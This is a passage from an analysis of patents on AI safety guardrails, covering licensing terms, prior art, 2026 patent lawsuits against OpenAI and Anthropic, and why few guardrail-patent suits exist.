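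A patent licence with the same condition would reach further, because a patent can also cover a competitor who writes all the code independently. But it would be an awkward way to spread guardrails, because companies with poor safety practices would be the least likely to qualify for a licence, although their users might need the guardrails most. The owner would also have to decide which companies counted as safe and be willing to sue any others that used the invention. No AI company appears to have licensed its safety patents on such terms, or to have offered all of them free to everyone.

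A researcher who only wants a technique to remain free can publish it, since the publication becomes prior art. Schultz and Urban explain why this often works badly. Examiners had only eight to 18 hours for each application, and material written for engineers often leaves out the basic explanations that an examiner needs. Patent lawyers may also describe familiar things in unfamiliar words, as in one patent that called a children's slide "an elongated trough". These problems may help explain why examiners in the guardrail files discussed earlier relied only on patents and patent applications. If a safety team publishes a new filter, someone else could still patent a close variant.

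### The lawsuits of 2026

The patents in the suits against OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern how AI systems work in general. Many Worlds 2T Innovations accuses OpenAI of infringing five patents on finding information, personalising results and generating content (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*).

In November, Flinn AI Technologies, a Texas company, sued OpenAI and Anthropic separately. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes the patents in the Anthropic case as covering attention, a technique that lets a model weigh which parts of its input matter most. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports, in an account ChatGPT wrote from the two complaints, that the company asserts the same five patents in both cases. The patents also concern memory, reasoning,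 retrieval and autonomous actions, and have 1,080 claims in total.

All five patents date from 2025, but the applications behind them go back to August 2015 and January 2016. Both dates are before the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design most current language models use. However, researchers had already described attention in neural networks in 2014, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have useful prior art.

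The ten-year gap also matters for guardrails, because a US applicant can file follow-up applications for years and write new claims aimed at competitors' products, provided the original specification supports those claims. A guardrail application from 2024 could lead to a patent in the 2030s that covers a product nobody has built yet.

One lawsuit against Anthropic involves safety research, although the patents at issue do not. Reuters reporter Brittain wrote in July that the University of Tennessee Research Foundation had sued Anthropic over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience. The complaint singles out the coding tool Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. Brittain describes the suit as probably the first patent case against Anthropic, but GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists an earlier one, which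 a plaintiff without a lawyer filed against Anthropic and five other companies in October 2025.

The foundation uses Anthropic's interpretability research as evidence, according to Hetzscholdt's *AI’s intellectual-property reckoning will not end with training data*, another analysis written by ChatGPT. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and Anthropic's staff have described a model's parts as "neurons" and "circuits". The foundation argues that these match the neurons and circuit elements in its patents. A court may well decide that a shared metaphor does not make two systems alike. But if a court accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to publish less about how their models work, which could slow safety research.

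Other cases have less to do with safety. Ex Parte, a litigation database, describes a suit in which a company called MITII targeted OpenAI's Sora app over animated messages. According to PatSnap, the court dismissed the suit after 119 days, and MITII cannot sue again on the same claims. *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware* (Weld, 2026) reports suits against five developers of transcription and customer service products.

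The closest case to a guardrail dispute concerns a web firewall. According to Ex Parte, the owner of a patent on detecting malicious activity in requests between programs sued in Texas in December 2025, alleging that a company's firewall and other security products infringed the patent. The firewall does a similar job to a guardrail, but it protects web applications, not language models.

### Why there are no guardrail suits

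The lack of reported suits over guardrail patents is only weak evidence that they obstruct nobody, because suits over AI patents are so rare that there would probably be few or none in any case. More than 32,000 patents in the main class for machine learning came out in 2025, while only 53 lawsuits filed in US district courts that year involved the class, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). That is about one suit for every 600 new patents. At that rate, even 500 guardrail patents would lead to less than one suit a year, and HiddenLayer's 39 to about one every 15 years. The true rate per patent is lower, because owners can also sue over patents from earlier years.

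Most guardrail patents are also recent, with HiddenLayer's oldest dating from 2023. Owners can still sue over recent patents. AI.Law, which sells software to lawyers, received a patent in November 2025, warned its competitor Eve Legal about infringement the following May and June, and then sued, according to ABA Journal's *AI.Law sues competitor Eve Legal for alleged patent infringement*. But an owner has more to gain by suing once competitors have substantial sales. Lawyers quoted by Robert expect a wave of suits over AI and data centres, much like those that followed the spread of the internet, Wi-Fi and smartphones.

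Some owners may be licensing their patents quietly, since companies seldom publish such deals. The security company Preamble filed its first application on blocking prompt injection in May 2022. In announcing the resulting patent, Preamble (2024) said it had the exclusive right to use or license the method. On its website, Preamble now offers licences to the patent alongside its consulting services. This shows that at least one owner wants to license a guardrail patent, but not that anyone has paid. A fee that Microsoft could easily afford could keep a start-up out of the market.

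Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. An engineer who takes a safety filter's training data to a new employer could prompt such a lawsuit even if no patent covers the filter.

Guardrail patents are new and patent suits are rare in general, which is enough to explain the lack of lawsuits over these patents. The lack of lawsuits is therefore only weak evidence that the patents do no harm. The narrow claims in some of them are better evidence. Even so, if a start-up drops a planned filter after its lawyer reads a competitor's patent, there will be no lawsuit and probably no public record of the decision.
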